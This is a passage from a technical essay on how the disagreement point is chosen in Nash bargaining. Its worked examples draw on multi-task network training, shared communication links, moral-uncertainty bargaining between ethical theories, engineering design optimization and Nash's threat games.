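| 0.0001 | 1.334 | 2.339 | 2.086 | 2.363 |

The two-phase method has the lowest total in every row. At a step size of 0.01, its lead over PCGrad is 0.06, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of either method (about 0.08). Its leads at smaller step sizes are much larger but hard to interpret, because its competitive phase always used a step size of 0.1, while the other methods took all 500 steps at the smaller size. Part of the difference probably comes from this faster start.

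A second test, with one random seed, varied how close to equilibrium the players had to be before bargaining began. Depending on the tolerance, the switch to bargaining came after 2, 4, 65, 78 or 95 steps, and the final total error was between 1.108 and 1.135. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness, but players are unlikely to be near an equilibrium after two steps, so the test also suggests that the equilibrium contributed little on this problem.

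A diagnostic in the paper's appendix raises a further doubt about the bargaining phase. When the competitive phase ran alone for about 450 steps, its total error averaged 0.72 over five runs. This is a training error, so it isn't strictly comparable with the errors in the table, but it is well below all of them. The competitive phase was also unstable, with an average error of 8 × 10²⁷ after about 270 steps, apparently because a single run had blown up. The bargaining phase may therefore help mainly by keeping training stable.

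The equilibrium affects the second phase in two ways. It sets the disagreement point, and each step also pulls the parameters back towards their equilibrium values, by a fraction that shrinks as training continues. The tests don't separate the two effects. The softplus function that keeps every gain positive also makes the baseline less exact. With the setting used in the tests, a region that has not improved counts as having gained 0.14, about as large as the final error in the right-hand region (0.16).

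To know whether the equilibrium is worth computing, a designer would need a run that starts the bargaining phase from the same parameters but uses a different baseline, such as the errors before training. The paper has no such run. Its other experiment, on generating images of handwritten digits, compares the full method only with the competitive phase alone.

The approach also requires each task to control some parameters of its own. The three regional networks provide a natural division. In a network whose tasks share all their parameters, the designer would have to assign each parameter to a task, and a different assignment could change the equilibrium and the baseline.

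### What a party can secure for itself

An equilibrium depends on a prediction of what the other parties would do. A party's *security level* is the most it can assure itself whatever the others do, so it needs no such prediction. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, gives the security level and an equilibrium as two candidates for the disagreement point. (His third candidate is a threat point.)

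The following game shows how the two can differ. Without coordination, A can send over a shared link or a slow private line. B can send normally or flood the shared link with repeated copies of its data. Each cell gives the units that A and B receive.

| | B sends normally | B floods the link |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the shared link | 30, 10 | 0, 5 |
| A uses the private line | 15, 25 | 15, 20 |

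B always does better by sending normally, and A's best response is to use the shared link, so the only equilibrium gives A 30 and B 10. A's security level is 15, because the private line guarantees that much and the shared link guarantees nothing. B's is 10, because sending normally never brings it less. If a coordinated link would carry 100 units, maximizing the Nash product splits them 60/40 with the equilibrium as the disagreement point and 52.5/47.5 with the security levels.

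The argument for security levels is that they leave little to dispute, since the designer can compute them from the payoff table alone and each party has only one. A party also never gets less than its security level in equilibrium, because it would otherwise switch to the action that guarantees that level. Any deal that gives every party more than an equilibrium does therefore also gives every party more than its security level.

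One objection to security levels is that they treat every possible action as equally relevant. B would lose at least 5 units by flooding the link and has no reason to do it, yet the possibility reduces A's share of the final split by 7.5 units. Narahari justifies the security level as what a player can count on even when the other player tries to hurt it as much as possible. This suits a designer who expects hostile behavior. If users only look after themselves, an equilibrium better describes what happens without agreement.

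In some games, it makes no difference whether the disagreement point is the equilibrium payoff or the payoff each player can guarantee. Narahari's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide whether to confess. Each gets a utility of −5 if both confess and −2 if neither does. Both confessing is the only equilibrium, and −5 is also the most that a prisoner can guarantee. Either disagreement point therefore leads to the agreement in which neither confesses.

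### When there are several equilibria

Suppose A and B choose between a fast channel, which carries 60 units for a user who has it alone, and a slow one, which carries 20. If both pick the same channel, their signals collide and neither gets anything. A coordinated schedule would carry 100 units. There are three equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Baseline | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the fast channel and B the slow one | 60, 20 | 70/30 |
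| A takes the slow channel and B the fast one | 20, 60 | 30/70 |
| Each picks the fast channel with probability 3/4 | 15, 15 | 50/50 |

A's allocation ranges from 30 to 70 across the equilibria, and game theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs. Leshem and Zehavi note that their interference game has extra equilibria when interference is very strong, with some users leaving parts of the band empty.

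Narahari suggests using a *focal* equilibrium, one that circumstances make the natural choice. If A has always used the fast channel, the first equilibrium is focal. The baseline then amounts to the status quo and is open to the same objection, that it carries past advantage forward. If nothing distinguishes the two users, a designer has good reason to choose a symmetric baseline. That could be the third equilibrium, or a coin toss between the first two, which gives each user 40 on average. Both lead to 50/50, as do the security levels of 15 each.

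When there are several equilibria, a program that searches for one returns the first it reaches, which hides the choice among them. The designer should start the search from several points and solve the bargaining problem with each equilibrium found as the disagreement point. If the resulting allocations differ by more than the parties would accept as an error, somebody has to choose the equilibrium openly.

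### Fallbacks that nobody observes and fallbacks that change

When coordination works, nobody sees what would have happened without it. Data from before the coordinator was installed on the link go out of date as the users and their equipment change, but the operator can refresh the estimate by switching the coordinator off for short trials. If the link carries 100 units with coordination and 40 without, a trial of one hour in every hundred reduces total traffic by 0.6 percent.

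The estimate from one trial may be poor. If each user's result varies by about 10 units from trial to trial, independently of the other's, averaging 25 trials reduces the typical error to 2 units per user and about 1.4 units in the split. Running more trials does not fix the error that arises when each trial is too short for the users to reach an equilibrium. Users who know that a trial will set their baselines also have a reason to behave differently during it, including by interfering with each other.

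Some controllers recalculate the disagreement point as they run. In model predictive control, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. *Cooperative Predictive Cruise Control* (2022) applies this to vehicles that bargain with one another, using a disagreement point that changes over time with the vehicles' states. *Coalitional Control* (2025), a survey, describes a scheme for linked subsystems in which the disagreement point is the largest loss of performance an agent will accept when it cooperates. The scheme lowers this limit each time the agent cooperates and raises it each time the agent refuses, so an agent that refuses is easier to satisfy in the next round.

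On the link, this means raising a user's baseline after a deal and lowering it after a failure. Suppose each deal moves the baselines halfway to the agreed split. If they start at (30, 10), the solution is 60/40, and the new baselines are (45, 25). By the axiom of disagreement point convexity, the solution stays at 60/40 as long as the feasible set does not change. If the capacity falls to 60 units, the old baselines would give 40/20, but the new ones add up to 70, so no deal is possible. The rule for refusals then lowers the baselines until a deal is possible again. A designer who raises baselines after agreements therefore also needs a rule for lowering them.

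### Agreeing before anyone knows the fallback

Sometimes the parties know that the disagreement point will take one of several values but don't yet know which. They can settle now, using the average of the possible values, or wait until they find out. According to Bossert and Peters's summary of 1990 work by Youngsub Chun and William Thomson, *disagreement point concavity* requires that settling now leave no party worse off, on average, than waiting (*Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, 1999).

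On a straight frontier, settling before or after the baselines are known gives the same split on average. Suppose the link's baselines are equally likely to be (30, 10) or (10, 30). Waiting leads to a split of 60/40 or 40/60, which average 50/50. Settling now on the average baseline of (20, 20) also gives 50/50.

On a curved frontier, settling early can benefit everyone. Suppose the frontier is a unit quarter circle and the disagreement point is equally likely to be (0.5, 0) or (0, 0.5). If the parties wait to learn which it is, each expects a utility of 0.690. If they settle now, using the average disagreement point (0.25, 0.25), each gets 0.707.

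But the Nash solution does not guarantee this benefit to every party. Suppose instead that the disagreement point is equally likely to be (0, 0) or (0.5, 0). Waiting gives A 0.775 and B 0.622 on average. Settling now, with the expected disagreement point (0.25, 0), gives A 0.772 and B 0.635, so A would rather wait. The egalitarian solution guarantees the benefit to every party when the feasible set is convex. In this example, it gives A 0.821 from settling now and 0.809 on average from waiting, and B also gains by settling now.

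The simplest way to handle an uncertain fallback is to put each party's expected disagreement utility into the objective. The designer should average utilities rather than physical quantities, because for a party that dislikes risk, the average utility differs from the utility of the average quantity. It also helps to fix the agreement before any party learns more about its fallback, since a party that discovers its fallback is strong will want to renegotiate.

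Bossert and Peters consider more cautious parties, who judge a rule by the smaller of their two possible gains. They call a rule *maximin efficient* if no other pair of outcomes, one for each disagreement point, would make the smaller gain larger for every party. A rule is maximin efficient exactly when it always picks an efficient outcome and, as the disagreement point moves, all parties' gains move in the same direction or stay the same. Such a rule follows one rising path from the disagreement point to the frontier. The egalitarian rule, whose path is the line of equal gains, is an example.

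The Nash solution fails this test on the quarter circle. When the disagreement point is (0.5, 0), A gains 0.343 and B gains 0.538. When it is (0, 0.5), these gains are reversed. The egalitarian solution gives each party a gain of 0.411 in both cases, so the smaller of each party's two gains is 0.411 instead of 0.343.

This result depends on counting gains over the fallback instead of final utility. A's lowest final utility is 0.538 under the Nash solution and only 0.411 under the egalitarian one. A party that worries about how little it may end up with would therefore prefer the Nash solution here. The designer has to know which of the two the parties care about before using the result. (If parties instead judged a rule by the larger of their possible gains, Bossert and Peters show that no rule could be efficient in this sense. Any rule could be beaten by promising different parties more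 in different cases.)

### When the parties report their own fallbacks

Asking the parties is often the easiest way to learn their fallbacks, but it gives them a reason to lie. On the two-user link, a user who overstates its fallback by 20 units gains 10 if the operator believes it.

If both users overstate their fallbacks, they can prevent a deal. Suppose they are splitting 100 units and their true fallbacks are 30 for A and 10 for B. If A claims 60 and B claims 50, no split satisfies both claims, so the program finds no bargain. The users are left with 30 and 10, even though a deal could have given them 60 and 40.

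Each user therefore wants to claim everything the other's claim leaves. If B claims 35, A does best by claiming 65, and each user then gets exactly what it claimed. The same is true of any two claims that add up to 100, as long as neither user gets less than its true fallback. A could end up with anything from 30 to 90 units, depending on who commits first or guesses better. The Nash product no longer affects the split, because the claims leave no surplus to divide.

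The operator can make false claims harder or less profitable in several ways:

- **Measure the fallback directly.** Trial runs and calculations from channel data replace the user's claim with something the operator can observe. A user can still interfere with the measurement, so the operator should choose the times of trials at random and take readings on its own equipment where it can.
- **Ask for evidence.** An old connection has bills and traffic records, and an offer from another operator has a contract. An auditor can check both more easily than a prediction of what a user would have done.
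- **Compare the claims with each other.** If trials show that the link carries only 40 units without coordination, claims of 50 and 10 can't both be true. This shows that someone has overstated but does not show who.
- **Fine false claims.** Suppose the operator audits one claim in ten, corrects any overstatement it finds and charges a fine. With two users, each overstated unit brings half a unit when nobody checks it, so the fine has to be at least 4.5 units per overstated unit to remove the gain. With ten users, an overstated unit brings 0.9 units and the fine has to be at least 8.1.

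An audit can also penalize honest mistakes. A user who is unsure of its fallback might understate it to avoid the fine, and would then lose half a unit for every unit it left out. The operator can reduce this risk by fining only overstatements larger than the normal error in its measurements. Users can then overstate by up to that margin without being fined, which shifts the split by at most half the margin if only one of two users does it, and not at all if both do it equally.

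## Choosing a baseline when the parties cannot walk away

An engineer can use the Nash product to choose a design that trades a machine's cost against its weight, and a person torn between two moral theories can use it to choose an action. Cost, weight and moral theories cannot negotiate or walk away, so there is no real outcome of disagreement to compare the baseline with. No trial run or audit could therefore show that a baseline is wrong, and the designer has to judge it by the choices it produces.

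### Moral theories as bargainers

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat each moral theory that a person finds plausible as a party. A theory's utility for an option is how good the option is according to that theory. The person's credence in each theory, meaning their degree of confidence in it, serves as the exponent on that theory's gain. With credences p_1 and p_2, the person picks the option, or the lottery over options, with the largest value of

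p_1 log(u_1 − d_1) + p_2 log(u_2 − d_2)

The product spares the person from comparing units across theories, as it does across people.

Talk of theories "bargaining" is only a metaphor, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, so they look for a disagreement point that gives satisfactory results. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, also finds no clear fact to settle the matter. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list these candidates:

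- The worst-case point over all options gives each theory its lowest utility from any option. They call it the anti-utopia point.
- The worst-case point over the Pareto frontier counts only the options on the frontier. Engineers call it the nadir point.
- The random dictator point gives each theory its average utility if a lottery, weighted by credence, picked one theory to decide. (Some proposals for an AI system that acts for all people use this baseline.)
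- A point fixed without reference to the options could be the result of doing nothing, or of doing whatever is best for nonmoral reasons.

### When there are only two options

With two options and two theories that disagree, the first three candidates all lead to the same choice. The proof takes four steps:

1. Scale invariance lets the designer give each theory's worse option a utility of 0 and its better option a utility of 1. Neither option beats the other on both theories, so both worst-case points are (0, 0).
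2. A lottery that picks theory 1's favorite with probability λ has expected utilities of λ and 1 − λ.
3. If p is the credence in theory 1, the objective is p log λ + (1 − p) log(1 − λ). Its slope is p/λ − (1 − p)/(1 − λ), which is positive when λ is below p and negative when λ is above p. The best lottery therefore has λ = p.
4. A random dictator also picks theory 1's favorite with probability p, so the Nash solution and the random dictator point coincide.

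The random dictator point lies on the frontier, so using it as the baseline leaves no surplus, and the answer is again λ = p.

Suppose James has 60 percent credence in a theory that favors a poverty charity and 40 percent in one that favors an animal charity, and that the value of a donation is proportional to its size. The Nash product is then largest when he gives 60 percent of his money to the poverty charity and the rest to the animal charity. This matches many people's wish to split their donations, but the objective scores a coin toss, weighted 60 to 40, that sends all the money to one charity just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be just as happy with the coin.

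A baseline of doing nothing can give a different answer. On the same scales, the formula for dividing a fixed amount gives λ = d_1 + p(1 − d_1 − d_2), cut off at 0 and 1. If the credences are equal and doing nothing has utility −1 under theory 1 and 0 under theory 2, λ is 0. Doing nothing is a greater loss under theory 1, and the best option under that theory has no chance of being chosen.

When doing nothing is the baseline and also lies on the frontier, it is always chosen, because any other option on the frontier lowers some theory's utility. A person who was 99 percent confident that they should kill one stranger to save two would still do nothing, because the remaining 1 percent would be enough to block the killing.

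Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also work out when a theory with very low credence determines the choice. Suppose a person has 99 percent credence that only humans matter and 1 percent credence in a theory on which insects matter enormously. One project saves 100 people, and the other relieves insects but saves nobody. With a worst-case baseline, the Nash solution gives the insect project a 1 percent chance. If the baseline is instead an imagined disaster that kills 10,000 people and is no worse for insects than the first project, the Nash solution selects the insect project with certainty, because the 100 lives are only a small part of the humans-only theory's gain over the disaster.

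### When the list of options changes

In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker is equally confident in a theory on which all sentient animals matter and one on which only humans do. The first four rows of this table give each theory's utilities for the options in the example. The last row is an extra option, added to show another difference between the baselines.

| Application | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
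|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Painful experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |
| Cash transfers plus a new factory farm | −50 | 10.1 |

The next table shows which application wins when the grant-maker has only the first three, and when either of the others also arrives.

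| Baseline | First three | With the rat experiments | With the factory farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all options | Eradication | Cash transfers | Cash transfers |
| Worst case over the frontier | Eradication | Eradication | Cash transfers |
| Random dictator | Eradication (7/9) or leaflets (2/9) | Eradication (7/9) or leaflets (2/9) | Cash transfers |
| Doing nothing, with utility 0 on both theories | Eradication | Eradication | Eradication |

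The rat experiments are worse than eradication on both theories, so nobody would fund them. But if the worst case is taken over all options, they lower the all-species baseline from 10 to −50. The all-species gains from cash transfers and eradication are then 60 and 65, which differ by only 8 percent. Cash transfers have the higher humans-only utility, 10 against 9, so they win on the product, 600 to 585. Adding the experiments, the worst option on the all-species theory, therefore moves the grant to cash transfers, the worst of the three original applications on that theory.

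Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to measure the worst case over the frontier, but doing so excludes only dominated options. The factory farm proposal is on the frontier because it is very slightly better for humans than any other option, and adding it switches the grant to cash transfers under both the frontier and random dictator baselines. Nash's independence axiom doesn't prevent this, since it applies only when the disagreement point stays the same. Of the four baselines, only doing nothing does not depend on which options are listed.

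Results can also depend on whether a person makes two decisions together or separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to reducing extinction risk or to supporting homeless people. She divides her credence equally between two theories:

| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
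|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk reduction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk reduction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny decides both questions together, letting two die and funding extinction risk reduction wins with either the frontier or the random dictator baseline. If she takes them one at a time, each is a two-option problem, so she tosses a coin for each and her expected utility is 0 on both theories instead of 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious defect, because any choice about how much to decide at once seems arbitrary. This is partly why they tentatively concluded that the bargaining approach is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected value across theories, but in the version published in 2024 they called the approach neither obviously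 superior nor clearly inferior.

### The party with the most to lose counts least

Suppose a policymaker gives equal weight to two worldviews. On the global worldview, suffering counts fully wherever it happens, while on the local worldview only what happens nearby counts. Compared with the status quo, policy A is worth 2 on the global worldview and 10 on the local one, and policy B is worth 4 and 6. With the status quo as the baseline, B has the higher Nash product, 24 to 20.

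Now suppose the policymaker measures gains from the worst possible outcome, a global catastrophe that is 10,000 units below the status quo on the global worldview and 2 units below it on the local one. The gains are now (10,002, 12) for A and (10,004, 8) for B. A has the higher Nash product, about 120,000 compared with 80,000 for B.

With the status quo as the baseline, switching from A to B doubles the global gain and cuts the local gain by 40 percent. With the catastrophe as the baseline, the same switch raises the global gain by 0.02 percent and cuts the local gain by a third. The more a party could lose in the worst case, the less an ordinary difference between options proportionally changes its factor in the product. Here, a worst-case baseline, though it may look cautious, gives almost no influence to the worldview on which the catastrophe matters most.

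A small drop in the global baseline is enough to cause the reversal. If the local baseline stays at the status quo, lowering the global one by a single unit produces a tie at 30, and lowering it further favors A. The worst case also depends on how many disasters the policymaker thinks to include.

If the policymaker allows lotteries, the status quo baseline gives B a 75 percent chance, the catastrophe baseline leads to A for certain, and the frontier and random dictator baselines both lead to a fair coin toss.

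### Giving each theory its own budget

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, base the disagreement point on property rights. They imagine that each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of a morally uncertain person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The baseline is what happens if all the representatives spend their shares as they like. Credence therefore affects the result through the baseline, and the product needs no exponents.

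One approach starts from the intuition that a person with 60 percent credence in a theory should spend 60 percent of their resources as it recommends. In one example, Jane is torn between a theory that favors deworming pills for distant children and one that favors local soup kitchens. Neither theory's representative can gain from a contract with the other, so Jane splits her money in proportion to her credences.

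The other baselines can differ from this split when one cause has diminishing returns. Suppose Jane's credences are equal, the value of deworming is proportional to the money spent, and the value of soup kitchens grows with the square root of the money. A worst-case baseline gives two thirds of the money to deworming, and the random dictator point gives it 63 percent. With separate budgets, each cause gets half, because that split is already on the frontier.

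Separate budgets do allow a deal when the theories work against each other. In another case, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. She can fund fertility, contraception or malaria nets. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to each, the utilities are

total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

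anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

With separate budgets, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception, so the effects cancel and both utilities are 0. Giving everything to malaria nets yields a utility of 3 on both theories and has the largest Nash product.

A deal remains possible when the credences are lopsided. If Jane has 90 percent credence in total utilitarianism, separate budgets give utilities of 8 and −8. The utilitarian representative would refuse to put everything into nets, which would yield only 3. But if the anti-natalist representative stops funding contraception, the Nash solution puts 78 percent into fertility and 22 percent into nets, for utilities of about 8.5 and −7.1. Both sides do better with this partial trade than with separate budgets, although Plant had expected the stronger side in such cases to reject a compromise and both sides to spend separately.

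The malaria deal depends on the conflict between the theories' favorite projects, because the nets are worth only 30 percent as much as the favorite on either theory. If the favorites don't affect each other and value is proportional to money, a shared project is worth agreeing to only if its value as a fraction of the favorite's value, added up over the two theories, exceeds 1. The nets reach only 0.6. A team that tried to divide a budget among worldviews found that there was usually no room for compromise, because each worldview had options that suited it so well that separate slices were better for everyone than any adjustment. A neutral baseline of zero did produce compromises, but many bargainers would have done better with their own slice, as the soup-kitchen representative would in the example with diminishing returns.

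When the options are indivisible, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket in place of a budget, which makes the baseline the random dictator point. In their example, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mine shaft and 20 canaries in another. A rescuer can save all the giraffes, save all the canaries, or leave both shafts alone, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. On one theory every animal counts as 1, and on the other a canary counts as a quarter of a giraffe. The lottery has expected utilities of 15 and 7.5. Leaving both shafts alone gives 16 and 8 in the paper's table, so the representatives agree to it. (The numbers of survivors actually imply 18 and 9, which only strengthens the case.)

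Where no deal is possible, the ticket version decides by lottery. If a person has 10 percent credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, there is a 10 percent chance that they will push him to his death. Of Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, one finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to do whatever the lottery would most probably pick, which here means not pushing.

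They also answer the objection about Jenny's two decisions by arguing that a person's options are the plans that person can decide on now, and that almost anyone could decide both of Jenny's questions together. This rule is reasonable for two questions on the same day, though people may differ in how far ahead they can plan.

The market analogy gives this baseline a rationale of its own, which the candidates on Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's list lack. But the analogy will mainly persuade people who already think that credence in a theory should entitle it to a share of the money.

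### Estimating the worst case for engineering objectives

Engineers often have to choose one design when several objectives conflict. If each test requires a slow simulation, they may use Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next design to test. With four or more objectives, a few hundred tests are too few to map the whole frontier. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, therefore look for a single balanced design. They use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which also requires a disagreement point.

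A standard choice is the nadir point, the worst value of each objective over the Pareto frontier. It is hard to find because the program has to explore designs that do very well on a few objectives and badly on the rest, which people rarely want. The *pseudo-nadir point* is easier to compute. The program minimizes each objective separately, then takes the worst value of each objective among the resulting designs. It needs those separate minimums anyway, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses the best value of each objective.

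With two objectives, the two points coincide. With three or more, the pseudo-nadir can be too high or too low, and the error can change the chosen design. Suppose six designs make up the frontier, and lower numbers are better:

| Design | Cost | Weight | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Lightest | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Quietest | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Loud | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Even | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lean | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |

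The cheapest, lightest and quietest designs give a pseudo-nadir of (6, 6, 6). The true nadir is (6, 6, 10), because the loud design is on the frontier although it is not the best on any single objective. With the pseudo-nadir as the baseline, the even design has a higher Nash product than the lean one, 27 to 24, but the true nadir reverses the ranking, with 88 for the lean design and 63 for the even one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in the version that maximizes the smallest fractional gain, also switches from the even design to the lean one. The true nadir is more accurate but isn't obviously better here. It makes noise count for less only because of the loud design, which neither rule would choose.

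The pseudo-nadir can also be too high. If two designs tie for the lowest cost and one is much noisier but otherwise identical, a program that returns the noisier one will record a noise level that isn't on the frontier.

To estimate the solution and its baseline together, Binois and colleagues draw many simulated versions of the objectives from the statistical model. They calculate the solution in each version and measure uncertainty by the spread of the solutions. They then run the test they expect to shrink that spread most, whether by locating the nadir or by improving knowledge of the center of the frontier.

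One experiment compared two baselines on the design of an electrical filter with eight variables and five objectives, using 80 initial tests and 70 chosen by the program. With the nadir as the baseline, the program tested some designs at the ends of the frontier, and 28 of the 70 chosen designs were no better than another tested design on any objective. With a Nash equilibrium between the objectives as the baseline, the number was 47, possibly because the program was searching for an equilibrium that itself lay off the frontier. Two runs on one problem are weak evidence about which baseline generally needs fewer tests. Engineers who know the worst value they would accept for an objective can use that limit instead of its nadir value.

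In *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026) compare search programs on problems where several parties each have their own objectives. A party's loss measures how far a set of designs is from that party's own frontier. The method subtracts each loss from a constant C and multiplies the results, so C acts as the disagreement point. To set C, Zhao and colleagues run a standard evolutionary search program ten times, take the largest loss for any party, and add a small margin.

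The value of C can change which set of designs has the higher Nash product, although Zhao and colleagues state that C only keeps the factors positive and "does not affect the relative comparison" between sets. In their own example, one set has losses of 5.18 and 1.78 for the two parties, and the other has losses of 5.42 and 0.40. They consider the first set the fairer compromise. Leaving aside the separate penalty they add for designs some party would find unacceptable, the first set wins by 3.46 to 3.25 when C is 6, but the second wins by 44.0 to 39.6 when C is 10. C has to be above 5.42 to keep every factor positive, and the second set wins once C exceeds about 6.19, so the fairer set wins only in a narrow range. One unusually bad design in the ten trial runs could push C out of that range.

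When the frontier is unknown, Zhao and colleagues score a set by the volume of outcomes it improves on, measured from a reference point. They divide each party's volume by the best volume any compared program achieved for that party, which changes only the units. The baseline is now a volume of zero, whose meaning depends on the reference point. Engineers who use either version should test how sensitive their results are to the choice of C or the reference point by trying several values.

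## Why the objective can reward the party able to do the most harm

A user who wants a larger share of a link can improve its own fallback or damage the other user's. A Nash-product objective rewards both equally. If two parties divide an amount C, A receives

(C + d_A − d_B) / 2

so A gains half a unit for each unit that B's fallback falls.

Suppose A has an option that it would use only if the talks failed, and that would then cost A a units and B b units. The fallbacks become d_A − a and d_B − b, and A's share rises by

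(b − a) / 2

The option to harm B increases A's share whenever using it would hurt B more than A. On the link with fallbacks of 30 and 10, the split is 60/40. If A could jam B's signal, losing 5 units itself and making B lose 10, the fallbacks would be 25 and 0 and the split would be 62.5/37.5. The users reach a deal, so A never jams the signal, but B still gets 2.5 units less.

If talks fail, A has to carry out the threat, which also harms A. A gains 2.5 units each time talks succeed and loses 5 each time they fail, so the threat is worth making as long as talks fail less than a third of the time. In general, the failure rate has to stay below (b − a)/(b + a).

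In larger groups, the objective favors a party that can hurt everyone at once. With N parties, an option that harms A by a units and every other party by b units raises A's share by (N − 1)(b − a)/N. If the jammer hits all nine other users in a group of ten, A gains 4.5 units. If it hits only one of them, A's share falls by 3.5 units, because the eight unharmed users also share in the larger surplus, while A is still harmed by jamming.

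On a curved frontier, whether a harm benefits A depends on the frontier's slope. Suppose B gives up m units of utility for each unit A gains near the solution. A small harm that lowers B's disagreement utility by b and A's by a then raises A's utility at the solution when b is more than m times a.

### Nash's game of threats

Nash included such options in his 1953 theory, which has four steps:

1. Each party commits to a threat, meaning the action it will take if there is no deal.
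2. The parties learn each other's threats.
3. Each party demands some level of utility.
4. If the parties can reach both demands together, each gets what it demanded. Otherwise both must carry out their threats.

Nash argued that the last two steps lead to the Nash solution, with the outcome of the two threats as the disagreement point. In the first step, each party therefore cares only about how its threat affects that solution. When the frontier is straight, A wants d_A − d_B to be as large as possible and B wants it to be as small as possible, so each chooses the threat that does best against the other's best reply.

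The earlier game in which B could flood the shared link shows how far this can move the split. The table gives A's fallback minus B's for each pair of actions.

| | B sends normally | B floods the link |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the shared link | 20 | −5 |
| A uses the private line | −10 | −5 |

B threatens to flood the link, and A's best response leaves it with −5. With this threat outcome as the disagreement point, A and B split the 100 units 47.5/52.5, compared with 60/40 when the equilibrium is the disagreement point. B gains 12.5 units from the threat because flooding would lower A's payoff by 30 units and B's by only 5. B ends up with more than half of the link even though its equilibrium payoff is lower than A's.

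Nash also reached the same answer from axioms. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, restates the two that concern threats:

- Taking actions away from a party never raises what that party gets.
- There is always some way to limit both parties to a single action each without raising what A gets, and likewise for B.

To see why these axioms lead to the threat point, suppose A loses every action except its best threat. By the axiom about taking actions away, A's result does not rise. By the other axiom, B can then be limited to some single action without raising A's result. This leaves an ordinary bargaining problem with a fixed disagreement point, in which A's best threat gives it at least its share from the threat game. So A must have received at least that share in the original problem. The same argument applies to B, and since no outcome gives both of them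 more, each gets exactly its share.

### The cooperative-competitive value

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) gives a formula for the result when the parties can pay each other in money or another resource that both value linearly. It splits any two-party game into two games. In the first, both parties receive the average of their payoffs. In the second, A receives half the difference between its payoff and B's, and B loses the same amount. Each party's *cooperative-competitive value*, or coco value, is the highest average payoff in the first game plus the value of the second game to that party.

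The paper's example has these payoffs for A and B:

| | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| A goes up | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| A goes down | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The largest total is 680, which gives each party 340 in the shared game. In the competitive game, A goes down and B goes right, which is worth 100 to A. The value is therefore 440 for A and 240 for B. To reach it, A goes down, B goes left, and A pays B 160.

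Neither party in this example threatens anything it would not do anyway, because (300, 100) is also the game's only equilibrium. In the flooding game, however, B would flood only to carry out a threat. Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited* found that when two parties can make side payments, all the major solutions with variable threats give the same outcome, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten. A designer who allows threats therefore can't avoid that outcome by choosing another of these solutions.

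Kohlberg and Neyman, in *Cooperative strategic games*, define a value for any number of parties that reflects their ability to threaten one another. For each group, it uses a contest between the group and everyone outside it, in which each side maximizes its own total payoff minus the other side's. A party's value is the average of the results for the groups it belongs to, with equal weight on each group size.

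Suppose three users get 10 units each without coordination and can share 100 with it, and A can silence either or both of the others without reducing its own payoff. A alone can finish 10 units ahead of the other two combined, A and one partner can finish 20 ahead of the third, and all three together get 100. Averaging these three values gives A 43.3, and the others get 28.3 each. If A couldn't silence anyone, each user would get 33.3. Maximizing the Nash product with the disagreement point set by A's threat to silence both others, d = (10, 0, 0), gives A 40.

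### A threat that leaves one side worse off than no deal

Treutlein gives a game in which using the threat point leaves one party worse off than it would be in the equilibrium without bargaining. A chooses a row, B chooses a column, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B chooses X | B chooses Y | B chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chooses P | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| A chooses Q | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

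The equilibrium is Q and Y, where each party gets 3. With that as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is (4, 4).

If B can commit to Z, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and A's by 6, the threat point is (−3, 2), and A cannot improve its position by switching to P. The Nash solution gives A a gain of 5.5 and B a gain of 2.75 over the threat point. The final payoffs are therefore 4.75 for B and 2.5 for A, which is less than A would have had without bargaining.

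Security levels, the most each party can guarantee itself, do not prevent this. Here they are −3 for A and 3 for B, and they give A an even worse result than the threat point does.

| Disagreement point | Link with flooding | Treutlein's game |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 60, 40 | 4, 4 |
| Security levels | 52.5, 47.5 | 2, 5 |
| Threat point | 47.5, 52.5 | 2.5, 4.75 |

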